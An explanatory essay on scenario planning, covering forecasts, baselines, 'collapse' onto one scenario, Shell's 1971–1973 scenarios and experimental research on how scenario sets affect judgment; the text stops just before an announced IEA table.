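# How organizations that build several scenarios end up planning for one

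## Scenarios, forecasts and planning baselines

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for an uncertain future. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, describe the usual practice as a small set of contrasting scenarios, each giving a plausible future and its possible effects on the organization. Trouble often starts after the scenario workshop, when the organization has to write a budget, hire people and order equipment. A budget has room for only one set of numbers, so the organization ends up acting on one scenario even though it has described several.

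To keep the terms apart, this section uses the example of an invented company that runs ferries between an island and the mainland. The government has announced a bridge, and the company will lose most of its business when the bridge opens, but nobody knows when that will be. The company's boats are getting old, and a new one takes two years to build and lasts thirty.

### Forecast, scenario, baseline

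A forecast is a claim about what will happen. The company's analyst might forecast that traffic will grow by 2% a year until the bridge opens, or that the bridge has a 25% chance of opening in the fourth year from now. The analyst can later compare such claims with what happened and record how accurate they were.

A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go, used to test plans rather than to predict. Herman Kahn, the American defense strategist who did much to spread the method, defined scenarios as attempts to describe "a hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to a given situation. Critics complained that scenarios might have little to do with reality. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) replied that nobody was using them as predictions, and that even an unrealistic scenario could help a discussion, if only by showing people why it was unrealistic.

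The ferry company might write three scenarios. In "On Time", the bridge opens in year four and commuters stop using the boats within a month. In "Toll Bridge", it opens in year six, but the toll is so high that freight stays on the ferries. In "Stalled", a court case delays construction for more than a decade, and the old boats have to keep running even though no one makes spare parts for them any more. The managers can ask whether ordering a new boat now would be a good decision in all three scenarios without believing that any of them will come true as written.

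Scenarios help managers much less when they are just three traffic figures marked high, medium and low. Pierre Wack, who ran scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, complained that most scenarios only put numbers on obvious uncertainties, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, thought these useless to decision-makers because they didn't help them understand what would drive the price up or down.

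Planners normally build scenarios in sets. *What If?* (Scearce and Fulton, 2004), a guide from the consultancy Global Business Network, explains that scenarios are hypotheses, so planners need several, usually three or four, to cover a range of possibilities. An exploratory scenario set is a group of scenarios that planners build together to cover different futures, without choosing one as the future they expect. Polytechnique Insights' *The scenario method* separates exploratory scenarios from normative ones, in which planners describe a future, usually one they want, and work backward to find a path to it. It also divides exploratory scenarios into those that continue present trends and those that vary the trends radically to show how different the future could be.

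A planning baseline is the single set of assumptions an organization uses to set its budgets, staffing and schedules. The ferry company's baseline might assume a bridge in year six, traffic growth of 2% a year and fuel at today's price. It looks like a forecast, but the company can adopt it while believing it is probably wrong, or because the bank wants one set of figures with the loan application.

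A planning baseline is useful because it lets planners fit a program to the money available. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had worked on the Democratic Party's platforms, gave an example at a 1965 meeting on long-range forecasting. He described the 1960 platform as a list of ideas, whereas the drafters of the 1964 platform had economic projections that left about $5.5 billion a year to spend, and they wrote a program to fit. A baseline also saves labor. Wack's colleagues at Shell's French company tried four scenarios, combining large or small supplies of natural gas with a liberalized or unchanged oil regime. They found that working out each one in the detail of a normal plan would almost quadruple their workload.

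The official future is harder to find in the files. It is the view of the future that an organization's members take for granted, whether or not anyone has written it down. (Scearce and Fulton use the term more narrowly, for the explicit statement of beliefs that a group had held implicitly.) At the ferry company, the official future might be that bridges in the region always open late. The baseline has the bridge opening in year six, yet the company renews its harbor lease for twenty-five years and nobody at the meeting questions it.

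Chermack and colleagues summarize González and Heracleous's insider study of NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2006 the center's leaders rejected scenarios that took account of growing commercial and international capabilities in space. Many thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic and preferred to assume that the center would continue to dominate the field. They wrote their own alternatives, which reinforced that assumption. The rejected work still had effects later, including alliances with outside partners.

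### Where the method came from

The magazine strategy+business traces scenario planning to the late 1940s, when Kahn was a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American defense research organization. He told brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Planners had almost no history of nuclear war to extrapolate from, and Kahn later said that one use of scenarios was that they could serve as artificial case histories where real ones were scarce. Scenarios also countered what he called "carry-over" thinking, the habit of picturing the year 2000 as much like 1965.

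Kahn's own early sets nevertheless had one central case. Planners at the Hudson Institute, the think tank Kahn founded, began with a "surprise-free" projection, which continued current trends and left out wars, depressions and revolutions. From it they built a "Standard World" and eight variations, some more integrated, some more inward-looking and some in greater disarray. In *Toward the Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener (1967) acknowledged that it would be very surprising if thirty-three years went by without many political and technological surprises, and suggested that a skeptical reader use the projection mainly as a norm to disagree with. The institute kept this arrangement in later work. *Hudson Standard World #1*, the first in a set of ten projections for 1975 to 2000, is largely business-as-usual. Organizing a set around one case is therefore as old as the published sets themselves, and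 not simply a later corruption of a method that once treated all futures alike.

Kahn and Wiener wrote for a commission on the year 2000 led by the sociologist Daniel Bell. Bell wanted it to consider several futures, partly because "a preoccupation with only one picture may foreclose alternative paths." Another member, Donald Schon, asked that if the group produced a set of views of the future, it "also design a process for their use." Kahn answered that a committee that met three times could not both exchange papers and produce a program of action. His objection was reasonable, but it left Schon's request unmet.

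In France, the philosopher Gaston Berger promoted *prospective*, the study of long-term futures as an aid to decision, and Pierre Massé brought it into the state planning office, which he headed from 1959 to 1966. Massé borrowed the idea of a strategy from game theory. On this view, a planning body should settle on a set of conditional decisions, one for each circumstance that might arise. The ferry company, for example, would decide today what it will do if the government signs the construction contract next spring and what it will do if the government does not.

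Practice fell short of this. Andersson and Prat (2015), in *Gouverner le « long terme »*, argue that the planners also meant to choose among futures, favoring the good ones and eliminating the bad, and that their published scenarios served largely to prepare the public for reforms. They add that *prospective* can look essentially symbolic, with no concrete place in decision procedures and no obvious effect on policy. Because they studied that symbolic role and did not measure effects, their account is weak evidence that *prospective* had none, though it does show that people doubted its effects early on.

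Companies were the last to take up scenarios, and they did so because forecasts had disappointed them. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) reports that by the end of the 1960s, many corporate planners believed their firms had spent millions preparing for futures that would never come. A Shell planning director later cited energy companies that had invested heavily in chemicals and nuclear power because of growth forecasts and ended up with chronic overcapacity.

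Shell introduced a planning system called Unified Planning Machinery in 1965. It covered the whole business from the oil well to the filling station and looked six years ahead, the first year in detail and the other five in outline. Wack thought managers had unconsciously designed it for a world of "more of the same." He argued that such forecasts are dangerous because they are right more often than not, so people come to rely on them, but they fail at the major shifts, when a company most needs warning. Shell's long-range studies pointed to such a shift in the oil market, and in 1971 the company began trying scenarios as a replacement for plans that rested entirely on one official future.

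### Collapse, and two things that resemble it

Collapse occurs when an organization has several scenarios on paper, however well written, but only one affects its decisions. Suppose the ferry company has three scenarios, but its boat order, loan, deckhand training and harbor lease all assume a bridge in year six. The company would do nothing differently if it dropped the "Stalled" scenario.

A company that budgets for a bridge opening in year six may still be planning for all three of its scenarios. Departments need common assumptions. If the crewing manager trained people for a bridge in year four while the technical manager bought boats for one in year twelve, the company would have boats without crews. So it may sensibly give every department the same baseline and use the other scenarios in other decisions. It might charter a boat for five years instead of buying one, because of "On Time",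 and set aside money for spare parts, because of "Stalled". Both decisions cost money, and neither would make sense if the managers were sure the bridge would open in year six.

Removing a scenario because of evidence is also not collapse. If the last court rejects the last challenge and the contractor finishes the piers, the managers rightly strike out "Stalled" and keep the other two scenarios. They can name what they learned and when they learned it. The decision is harder when evidence only makes a scenario less likely, lowering its probability from, say, 30% to 10%. Whether the company should still spend money preparing for "Stalled" then depends on how badly it would suffer if the scenario came true. Kahn's advice leans toward keeping such scenarios for a while, on the grounds that history tends to produce sequences of events that most observers would have found implausible beforehand,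 and sometimes even afterward.

An outsider could see a published set of scenarios and a single budget at each of these companies, and would have to look at the decisions each one made to tell the companies apart.

### Which case is the favored one?

It is easy to assume that an organization planning on one case has picked the middle one. It may not have. Suppose the ferry company's analyst gives these chances for the opening of the bridge:

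| Years from now | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The mode is the most likely value, here year four. The median is the value with even odds on either side, here year six, with a 45% chance of an earlier opening and a 45% chance of a later one. The mean is the average weighted by probability, found by multiplying each year by its chance and adding the results (0.3 + 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 1.2 + 1.8 + 3.0), which gives 8.4 years.

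The mode, median and mean differ because the distribution is lopsided. Builders can't finish a bridge much faster than the work allows, but they can be late by almost any amount, and the late cases affect the mean most. If the analyst moved the last 15% from year twenty to year forty, the mean would rise to 11.4 and the mode and median would stay the same. If that 15% instead represented the chance that the bridge is never finished, there would be no finite mean, but the median would still be six.

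The "most likely" scenario can still be improbable, and which scenario is most likely depends on how planners divide up the future. Year four is the most likely year for the bridge to open, but there is a 75% chance that it will open in a different year. If the same analyst had only two scenarios, "within five years" and "later", "later" would be more likely, at 55%. Kahn and Wiener faced a similar problem. They described their Standard World as the least improbable future, which makes it a kind of mode, but conceded that over such long periods the probability curve often seems very flat and the choice becomes almost arbitrary.

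The favored case may also be none of the three. The company might plan on ten years because its bank lends for ten years, even though the analyst gave year ten no chance. Or it might plan on three years because a cautious director wants to be ready early. These habits have different merits, and which one serves the company best depends on the consequences of planning for a date that is too early or too late.

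### Safety frameworks and timelines

In AI development, a frontier safety framework is a developer's policy that links levels of dangerous capability in its models, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, to the safeguards it will require at each level. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Ideally it is a full probability distribution, like the analyst's table for the bridge, but people often quote a single year. That year might be a mode, a median or a date the speaker considers early but worth preparing for, and it means little unless the speaker also says which capability they are forecasting.

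## Checking whether a plan still uses more than one scenario

An organization's internal papers usually show whether it still uses more than one of its scenarios. The five checks below are a way to read those papers.

| Check | What counts as a pass | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | At least one budget or schedule has a second set of figures, worked out from a different scenario | Budget annex, investment appraisal, construction schedule |
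| Decisions | Managers can name a choice they would have made differently with only the baseline | Board paper giving the option they turned down, and why |
| Reserves | The organization holds money, capacity or authority that the baseline does not call for | Reserve line in the accounts, option clause in a contract, written delegation of powers |
| Triggers | Before the event, someone wrote down an indicator, a threshold, an owner and an action | Dated contingency plan or board resolution |
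| Revision | When the evidence moved, managers changed the content of the plan and not only its dates | Two successive plans, with a record of what managers learned in between |

We compiled this list from the literature on scenario planning. The Reserves, Triggers and Revision items are based on *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025), which argues that scenario work is seldom enough on its own. The paper recommends that managers also make flexible investments, monitor outside indicators and ask whether the scenarios are still valid.

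The Numbers and Decisions checks come mostly from a study by Wade and co-authors, as summarized by Chermack and colleagues. Wade's team read the public reports of 24 large Australian companies in six sectors with high exposure to climate risk. Most of the companies gave little detail on how they built their climate scenarios or how the scenarios affected strategy, and only some reported a concrete change in investment, business model or risk management. A company may have done more than its public report shows, so the checks rely on internal papers where they are available.

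The check for numbers on more than one scenario is the easiest to pass and gives the weakest evidence, because a planner can work out a second budget that nobody reads. A band of 10% on either side of the baseline shouldn't count, since it tests the same scenario with slightly different figures. A single figure that managers took from the middle of three scenarios shouldn't count either.

The Decisions check compares a decision with the one the organization would have made using a single scenario. The ferry company's five-year charter passes if the board paper shows that the company would have bought a boat if it had considered only a bridge in year six. Mentioning the scenarios isn't enough. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history of Shell's scenario work by a former planner and a former executive there, recalls that Wack spoke of the "corporate rain dance" in his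 retirement talks to Shell's managing directors. This was a yearly planning ritual that has no effect on the weather, although people use it afterward to explain everything neatly.

This check can also miss scenarios that were useful but changed nothing. Managers may test a decision against every scenario and find that the baseline choice is best in all of them, which Schoemaker and Phadnis call a "no regret" move. It is therefore better to look at a series of decisions than at one. Schoemaker and Phadnis also describe a chemical producer, Alchemy, that tested its supply chain strategy for Asia and the Pacific against four scenarios in about 2011. By mid-2014 the initiatives that worked in most of the scenarios had gone ahead smoothly, and the company was suspending those that suited only one. Alchemy passes the check on Decisions, but the suspensions may have weakened its result on Reserves,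 because an initiative that works in only one scenario is sometimes the protection against that scenario.

A real reserve against other scenarios costs money even if the baseline comes true. Schoemaker and Phadnis give the example of twin-engine aircraft, which fly longer routes to stay within reach of an airport where they could land on one engine. The airline pays for the longer route whether or not an engine fails. A general fund for cost overruns is not this kind of reserve, because the company would need it under the baseline too.

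Triggers have four parts because planners often stop after choosing an indicator. The US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, had 15 experts rate about 100 signals every quarter. Experts and managers then debated the 20 to 30 most relevant. The agency therefore noticed early that businesses were adopting radio-frequency tags more slowly, and it adjusted its logistics strategies sooner. It has an indicator and people to watch it, but a full trigger would also include the level at which the agency acts and the action it takes. At the ferry company, a full trigger might be that the technical manager orders two spare engines if the government hasn't signed the construction contract by March 31.

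For Revision, suppose a court delays the bridge by two years. If the company moves the opening from year six to year eight and shifts every other date to match, it has only re-dated its baseline. To revise the plan, the managers would also have to ask whether one successful lawsuit makes "Stalled" more likely, and whether to buy more spare parts now. Shifting the dates is the right response to some news, such as a late delivery of steel. But if the baseline slips year after year while nothing else in the plan changes, that suggests the company is planning for only one scenario.

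A scenario set that fails all five checks has collapsed. If it fails only some, the Decisions and Reserves checks should count most, because an organization has to give something up to pass them.

### Shell from 1971 to 1973

Shell's early scenarios are the standard example of successful scenario planning, and Wack's 1985 article is the usual source for them. Shell kept running its old forecasting system, Unified Planning Machinery, during the experimental first year, 1971.

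The planners wrote four scenarios. They took the first, which assumed no surprises, almost whole from the forecasting system. In the second, the governments of the oil-producing countries tripled their tax on oil when their agreement with the companies came up for renegotiation in 1975, and economic growth slowed. In the third, growth was half the expected rate, and in the fourth, coal and nuclear power gained at the expense of oil.

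The 1971 scenarios covered a wide range and each was consistent, but top managers could not use them to decide what to do. Wack describes the usual reaction as "So what!" He notes that these managers were used to uncertainty and often had to decide whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration. But when they drilled, they could reason from geological theory and similar sites, whereas the scenarios gave them only the raw uncertainties. Schoemaker and Phadnis offer a different explanation, that a small group of planners in London had not involved enough senior leaders. On either explanation, the 1971 set fails the Decisions check. It probably fails the Numbers check too, since the old system was still producing the forecasts.

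Michael Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, is one of Pierre Wack's main critics. His *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) links the planners' 1971 work on coal and nuclear power to Shell's purchase in 1973 of half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a design for a gas-cooled reactor. Jimmy Davidson, Shell's head of planning at the time, also later credited the planners with the company's investments in both. Shell eventually concluded that it could not build the reactor profitably, and Gulf bought out Shell's share in 1981.

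If Jefferson and Davidson are right, a scenario other than the baseline did change where capital was invested, and the result was an expensive mistake. The checks can show that a scenario affected a decision, but not that it improved the decision. The scenarios may also have been only one cause of the mistake. *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022), a study based on Wack's papers and British government archives, reports that Wack's colleague Ted Newland had already encouraged Shell to move into coal and nuclear power in an earlier report on the year 2000.

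In September 1972 the planners presented six new scenarios in two families. In the A family, an interruption of the oil supply coincided with the 1975 renegotiation. Depending on the scenario, private companies then solved the shortage, governments stepped in, or nobody solved it and there was an energy crisis. In the B family, enough oil somehow reached the market.

Wack's team did not believe in the B scenarios. They built them to show managers what would have to happen for business to go on as usual. One required some ten years of low economic growth. Another, which they called "three miracles", required the following:

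- Oil companies would make very large finds in every oil region at once. Shell's exploration staff gave this a 30% chance in each region taken singly. If the regions were independent, the chance of success in even four of them together would be under 1%.
- Producing countries would pump as much as consumers wanted and put the surplus money in the bank, where inflation would eat into it.
- No war, accident or unexpected peak in demand would occur, because there would be no spare capacity to meet it.

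In the remaining B scenario the world muddled through, and Wack calls it "a totally artificial construct."

The presentation persuaded top management to use scenarios in the central offices and the larger operating companies, and to informally warn the governments of oil-importing countries. Shell then asked its main refining and marketing companies to test their current strategies against two A scenarios and to check the results against the muddling-through scenario. A company that followed this procedure honestly would have had a good chance of passing the Decisions check. But over the following months, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's "critical decision centers" were acting on the scenarios and preparing for the A family.

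People often quote that figure as a measure of how far the scenarios had influenced managers. Wack doesn't explain how he counted, so it is best read as an informed impression. It also measures something slightly different from the five checks, because a manager who had given up on expansion and now planned only for a disruption would count toward Wack's third while still planning for one future.

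### Several futures or a better baseline

In 1973 the planners decided that the disruption was now certain and made it their surprise-free scenario, which two years earlier had been continued growth. They dropped the B family for three reasons. Economies were booming, so the low-growth scenario was no longer plausible. Talks with governments had convinced the planners that governments would react only after a crisis, so nobody could count on the foresight that muddling through required. The three miracles were as unlikely as before.

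The plan clearly passes the Revision check because the planners changed the content of the central case and could name the evidence that led them to do so.

What remained of the other futures is harder to establish. Shell's planners still didn't know when the disruption would come, how high prices would go or how governments would respond, and they kept alternatives on some of these points. They ran three simulations, with the oil shock coming before, during or after a normal economic downturn. They also considered two types of government response, leaving matters to the market or intervening. They expected West Germany to lean toward the market and France toward intervention, and concluded that each national company would have to decide for itself. Shell did decentralize further, and the authority this gave the national companies is the nearest thing to a reserve in Wack's account.

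Many Shell executives didn't want to slow the building of refineries and tankers, so the planners worked out what would happen if the disruption came 5 or 15 years late. They regarded both of these "phantom" scenarios as illusions and used them to measure regret, meaning how much worse off Shell would be than if it had made the best choice for what actually happened.

The five-year delay matched the typical time needed to bring a new oil facility into service, and the fifteen-year delay matched the time needed to write off its cost. Suppose Shell cancels a refinery and the disruption comes five years late. The refinery would have opened just as the market turned, so Shell has little to regret. If the disruption comes fifteen years late, the refinery would have had time to pay for itself, and canceling it looks like a loss.

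The phantoms therefore pass the Numbers check, or come close. They also pass the Decisions check if the regret ever changed a choice, but Wack names no project that Shell kept or stopped because of it. He reports no triggers either.

Shell's planners replaced one baseline with a better one on the main question, the direction of the oil market, but kept several possibilities open on timing and government responses. The phantoms covered a late disruption, but the planners did not allow for a world in which it never came. This was partly deliberate. Wack thought a decentralized company needed a "common view" of its new circumstances, and that without one its separate strategies would end in "management anarchy". He wanted to change the official future, and a planner with that aim has reason to favor one scenario over the others.

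Documents from the time support the same conclusion, with some complications. Jefferson quotes the scenario book of January 1973, whose stated purpose was to help Shell "survive in a wide range of futures". In May 1973 the planning group issued a paper with a single scenario, of a threat to the industrialized world. But that paper urged governments to act, so it is weak evidence of what Shell used for its own plans. The paper also acknowledged that the scenario rested on "an extreme assumption", which is much more cautious than Wack's recollection in 1985 that "we knew it would happen." By October 1974 the planners had returned to a pair of long-term scenarios, one gloomy and one hopeful, and disagreed about whether to take the hopeful one seriously.

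### The dispute over the effect on Shell

In favorable accounts, Shell saw the oil crisis coming and prepared. In *The man who saw the future*, published in strategy+business, the journalist Art Kleiner writes that during 1972 and early 1973 the planners warned that oil could rise from about $2 a barrel to as much as $10, and that Shell began to restore many ordinary cost savings it had neglected while growing fast. But he adds that Shell often seemed to ignore its own scenarios. Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005) go further than Kleiner in crediting scenarios. In *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, they write that scenarios helped determine Shell's business, both in producing oil and in refining and selling it.

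Jefferson challenged this version in a 2012 article, and his later history gives some of the details. He reports that the highest price in any scenario in the January 1973 book was $6.15 a barrel. By Kleiner's figures, the price reached $13 by 1975. Jefferson also disagrees with Wack about the economic damage. Wack writes that the timing simulations led Shell to prepare for a much worse downturn than it would otherwise have expected. Jefferson, who arrived while the embargo was still in place, found the growth and inflation estimates circulating at the time too optimistic, and says the crisis hit harder than Shell's operating companies had anticipated.

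The dates matter even more when judging the scenarios' effect on investment. Wack heads his account of the 1973 scenarios "The Rapids", but Jefferson traces that name to the book of October 1974. Wilkinson and Kupers count six scenarios in January 1973 and two more, on the likelihood of an energy shortage, nine months later. That would put the new pair in October, the month of the embargo. A company that needs about five years to bring a plant into service can't have redirected much construction between the new scenarios and the embargo. Wack says the events of October convinced any managers who still had doubts. At least some of the change that people credit to the scenarios was probably a response to the crisis.

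Wilkinson and Kupers interviewed almost every surviving veteran of Shell's scenario team. They say that scenarios about a particular project or country led to better decisions, but that global ones did so "only indirectly." They have no solid examples of Shell anticipating developments better than its competitors, and they call the story about the 1970s oil crises a mythology. In their later book, which Fosbrook quotes, they describe the evidence of a direct link to strategy as "circumstantial, at best." Their assessment deserves some weight because both had worked at Shell and think well of the method.

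In Jefferson's experience, the scenarios mainly reduced enthusiasm for heavy investment. In the mid-1970s, Shell's chemicals planners were considering a major expansion, and he persuaded them that an apparent recovery in demand was only customers refilling their stocks. In 1981, senior managers were encouraging the refinery planners to make a case for expansion, and he used a scenario called "Hard Times" to talk them out of it. Both examples include a choice and an alternative, as the Decisions check requires. However, both come from after 1973, and in both Jefferson is describing his own success.

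The best evidence of a changed decision in 1973 concerns politics. Turnbull agrees with much of Fosbrook's skepticism about the legend but argues from Wack's papers that the forecasts did influence the company. Shell's leaders decided to warn the governments of oil-importing countries, and in October 1973 Wack and others visited some of them to argue for saving energy. Shell hoped that lower demand would weaken the threat of nationalization. An oil company that expected existing trends to continue would have had little reason to encourage its customers to buy less oil, so Shell appears to pass the Decisions check. However, Turnbull's evidence for the leaders' decision is partly Wack's later recollection.

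How far to trust Wack depends on the claim he is cited for. He was describing his own work twelve years afterwards, when he was a consultant on scenarios. Fosbrook shows that later publicity did much to make the Shell scenarios famous. Napier Collyns, a scenario team member who went on to do public relations for Shell, arranged for Wack's articles to be published, and Kleiner and his editor then built up the picture of Wack as a visionary. Two earlier articles from inside Shell, by DuMoulin and Eyre in 1979 and by the managing director André Bénard in 1980, treat scenarios as an ordinary business tool and don't mention Wack.

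Wack is more believable when he describes failure. He had no obvious motive to invent managers' indifference to the first scenarios or to say that only a third of them acted on the second set, and Turnbull also finds that the 1971 presentation led to little action. Wack's claims about what the 1973 scenarios achieved are less secure. Jefferson is a useful corrective, but he was not at Shell before the embargo, and he has a rival claim of his own, having privately guessed at oil prices of $10 to $12. Dated investment papers from before and after each presentation would be better evidence than any of these memories. Fosbrook notes that Shell insiders organized and financed the only public collection of the company's scenario records.

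## Building and presenting the set: number, names and probabilities

Anyone who builds a scenario set has to decide how many scenarios to write, what to call them and whether to state how likely each one is. Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, reviewed 137 articles and found no theory or evidence to explain why planners should prefer one method of building scenarios over another. There is more evidence on how scenarios affect readers, because several teams have measured how people's forecasts and recommendations change after they read one or two scenarios. Most of these experiments used students, and some of the results are unfavorable to scenario planning.

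### How many scenarios

A single scenario takes little work to write and is easy to discuss, but readers tend to shift their views toward it. The best evidence from working professionals is in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014). Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues ran three one-day workshops for US transportation agencies that were deciding which roads, rail lines and ports to invest in over the next 30 years. The participants were freight executives, government planners and other specialists.

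A few days before the workshop, and before seeing any scenario, each participant judged every proposed investment and stated how confident they were. At the workshop they studied one scenario in a group and judged the investments again. They then heard how other groups had rated the same investments in two or three other scenarios, and gave their judgments a third time.

At one workshop, held at an ocean port, participants judged 15 investments before and after working through a single scenario, and 71% of the judgments changed. The changes tended to fit that scenario. When a group found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgments about it became more favorable, compared with 47% of all changed judgments. When the group found it wasteful, 69% became less favorable, compared with 53% overall. Participants who had been certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgments.

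Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, tested whether reading both a good and a bad scenario makes people less sure, as one might expect when they see that things could go either way. The participants were 68 business students at Bilkent University in Turkey. They saw 20 weeks of past demand for each of six phones and tablets, forecast demand for week 21 and decided how many units to make. The researchers had generated the figures at random around a fixed average of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. One group saw only the past demand. The other two also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for every product, worded mildly for one group and strongly for the other.

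Students without scenarios missed the right answer by 17 units on average, compared with 23 or 24 for students with scenarios and 11 for a commercial forecasting program. The students with scenarios also made worse production plans. They were just as overconfident as the other students, since all three groups greatly underestimated how much demand varied.

The likely reason is that everyone gave too much weight to the most recent week, and the students with scenarios gave it about 40% more weight than the others did. They seem to have believed the optimistic scenario and discounted the pessimistic one when sales had just risen, and to have done the reverse when sales had just fallen. They still rated the scenarios' usefulness for forecasting above 4 out of 5.

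A second scenario can also change how people read the first. In two other experiments, described in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, Goodwin, Gonul and colleagues (2019) asked people to forecast product demand or a stock index, assuming that a particular scenario came true. People who had also seen the opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts and were more confident in them, although seeing it should have made no difference.

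People may prefer one scenario of a pair because they want it to happen. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) asked undergraduates when they would finish an upcoming assignment. In one experiment, some students first wrote a best case and a worst case. On average, they finished about three days before the deadline in the best case and less than half a day before it in the worst case. Their predictions followed the best case and showed no clear relation to the worst case, whichever they had written first. Across all students in the experiment, the average prediction was 1.8 days early and the average finish was 0.7 days early, so the worst case was usually the more accurate of the two scenarios.

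In a later experiment, people did take pessimistic scenarios into account when predicting someone else's finishing time. If managers behave the same way, a department sponsoring a project is a poor judge of the bad scenario for it, and a colleague from another department might do better.

The evidence on whether extra scenarios make people less confident is contradictory. In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had 186 people (psychology undergraduates, according to Phadnis) read one, two or no scenarios and then make forecasts for the next fifty years. Reading any scenario raised confidence, and people who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one. Paul Schoemaker had found the opposite in 1993, when MBA students widened the ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, though he had no control group. Newby-Clark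 and colleagues noticed that, in studies up to 2000, confidence rose when researchers supplied the scenarios and fell when people wrote their own.

The transportation experts fit neither result. At the port, their average confidence was 81% both before the workshop and after they had seen all the scenarios. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016) reports 343 pairs of before-and-after judgments from the workshop at Washington State's transportation department. Participants dropped from the highest level of confidence in 51 of them and rose to it in 50. A designer can't count on additional scenarios to make managers less confident, although many individual judgments will change.

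A set of three scenarios has a middle one. *Choice Based on Reasons* (Itamar Simonson, 1989) found in experiments with students that a product tends to gain buyers when it becomes the compromise between two others. In *Choice in Context* (Simonson and Amos Tversky, 1992), people divided evenly between a $170 camera and a $240 one, but when the researchers added a third at $470, 57% chose the $240 camera and 22% the cheapest. The 1989 study also found that the effect tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others, as managers do when they submit a budget.

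The middle scenario is easy to defend in a meeting because nobody can call it too rosy or too gloomy, but planning for it does not make it happen. Wack expected managers to pick the middle scenario when given three along one dimension, and to split the difference when given two, according to *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001). Direct tests are scarce. Goodwin and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment in which Schnaars and Topol gave forecasters optimistic, pessimistic and middle-ground scenarios, and the forecasters became more confident but no more accurate. This result is consistent with Wack's worry but does not prove it.

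The middle scenario also depends on which extremes the designer chose. If the ferry company wrote scenarios for a bridge opening in years six, twelve and twenty, the middle one would be year twelve, even though the analyst's figures put the chance of the bridge opening before then at 70%.

An even number of scenarios has no obvious middle one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used an even number in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000). Its writing team sorted 40 scenarios into four families, partly to avoid suggesting a central case. The team had reason to be careful, because researchers had mostly used just one of the IPCC's six earlier scenarios, IS92a. But climate modelers could not run all 40 scenarios. The main model runs for the IPCC's 2007 assessment used three of them (B1, A1B and A2, from least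 to most projected warming by 2100), and A1B became the kind of convenient mid-range case that the writing team had tried to avoid.

The case for larger sets depends more on what people choose than on how well they forecast. In the third workshop Phadnis and colleagues ran, 27 experts at a federal agency picked an investment strategy for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. Before the workshop, they chose the least flexible strategy, funding specific projects immediately, 65% of the time. After seeing several scenarios, they chose it 50% of the time. The share choosing a more flexible strategy, committing money to regions but not yet to projects, rose from 12% to 23%.

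This is encouraging, but half the answers still favored the least flexible strategy, and the questionnaire identified which strategies were flexible. None of the experts had to face the consequences of their recommendations. There was also no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had some of the same effect. The researchers treated the 351 answers as independent in their tests, although only 27 people gave them, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

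Even so, this experiment is closer than the student ones to what scenarios are for. Goodwin and colleagues asked for a best forecast of next week's sales, and a company that uses scenarios to produce such a forecast should take their result seriously. The evidence is weaker for the ferry company, which is choosing between buying a boat and chartering one, but it favors showing the managers several scenarios.

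### What to call them

Planners can label scenarios with neutral codes, names that suggest a story, levels such as "high" and "low", or terms for a scenario's standing in the set, such as "reference" or "base case".

Even neutral codes such as "Scenario A" and "Scenario B" may not keep people from planning for only one scenario. The students in the experiment with phones and tablets saw those labels and still appear to have followed one scenario and ignored the other. Codes are also hard to remember, which matters if managers are supposed to recall a scenario two years later, when its first signs appear.

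A story name is easier to remember and can help an unfamiliar scenario compete with the official future. Phadnis and colleagues describe how senior managers at the delivery company UPS considered four scenarios. One of them, "Brave New World", described a deregulated, global market and strongly influenced the company's 2001 purchase of Mail Boxes Etc., a chain with more than 3,500 shops. Names can also discourage readers, as when Shell's planners called a scenario "three miracles" to show managers how much good luck it required. It is hard to know how much the names themselves contributed, since both scenarios came with detailed arguments.

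The tone of the text may matter as well, but the results differ. Goodwin and colleagues found no difference between mild and strong wording when students read both an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. *Judgmental adjustments and scenario use* (Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin, 2020), a later study of 118 people who each read only one scenario, found that stronger wording did affect individual forecasts. Perhaps two strongly worded scenarios offset each other, while a reader with only one has nothing to compare it with.

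Names that describe a scenario's standing, such as "realistic", are the riskiest because they lead readers to use that scenario. They can also be wrong. In the first experiment by Newby-Clark and colleagues, students wrote a best-case, worst-case or "realistic" scenario for finishing an assignment, and independent raters scored each for optimism on a ten-point scale. The best cases averaged 8.5, the realistic ones 7.4 and the worst cases 2.7. A project team's "realistic" scenario may well be a slightly toned-down best case, and the label will discourage anyone from checking.

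The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy oil-importing countries, has renamed and rearranged its scenarios several times. It publishes them every year in the *World Energy Outlook*, which many governments and energy companies use, and insists that none of them is a forecast. The table shows the main scenarios in selected editions.

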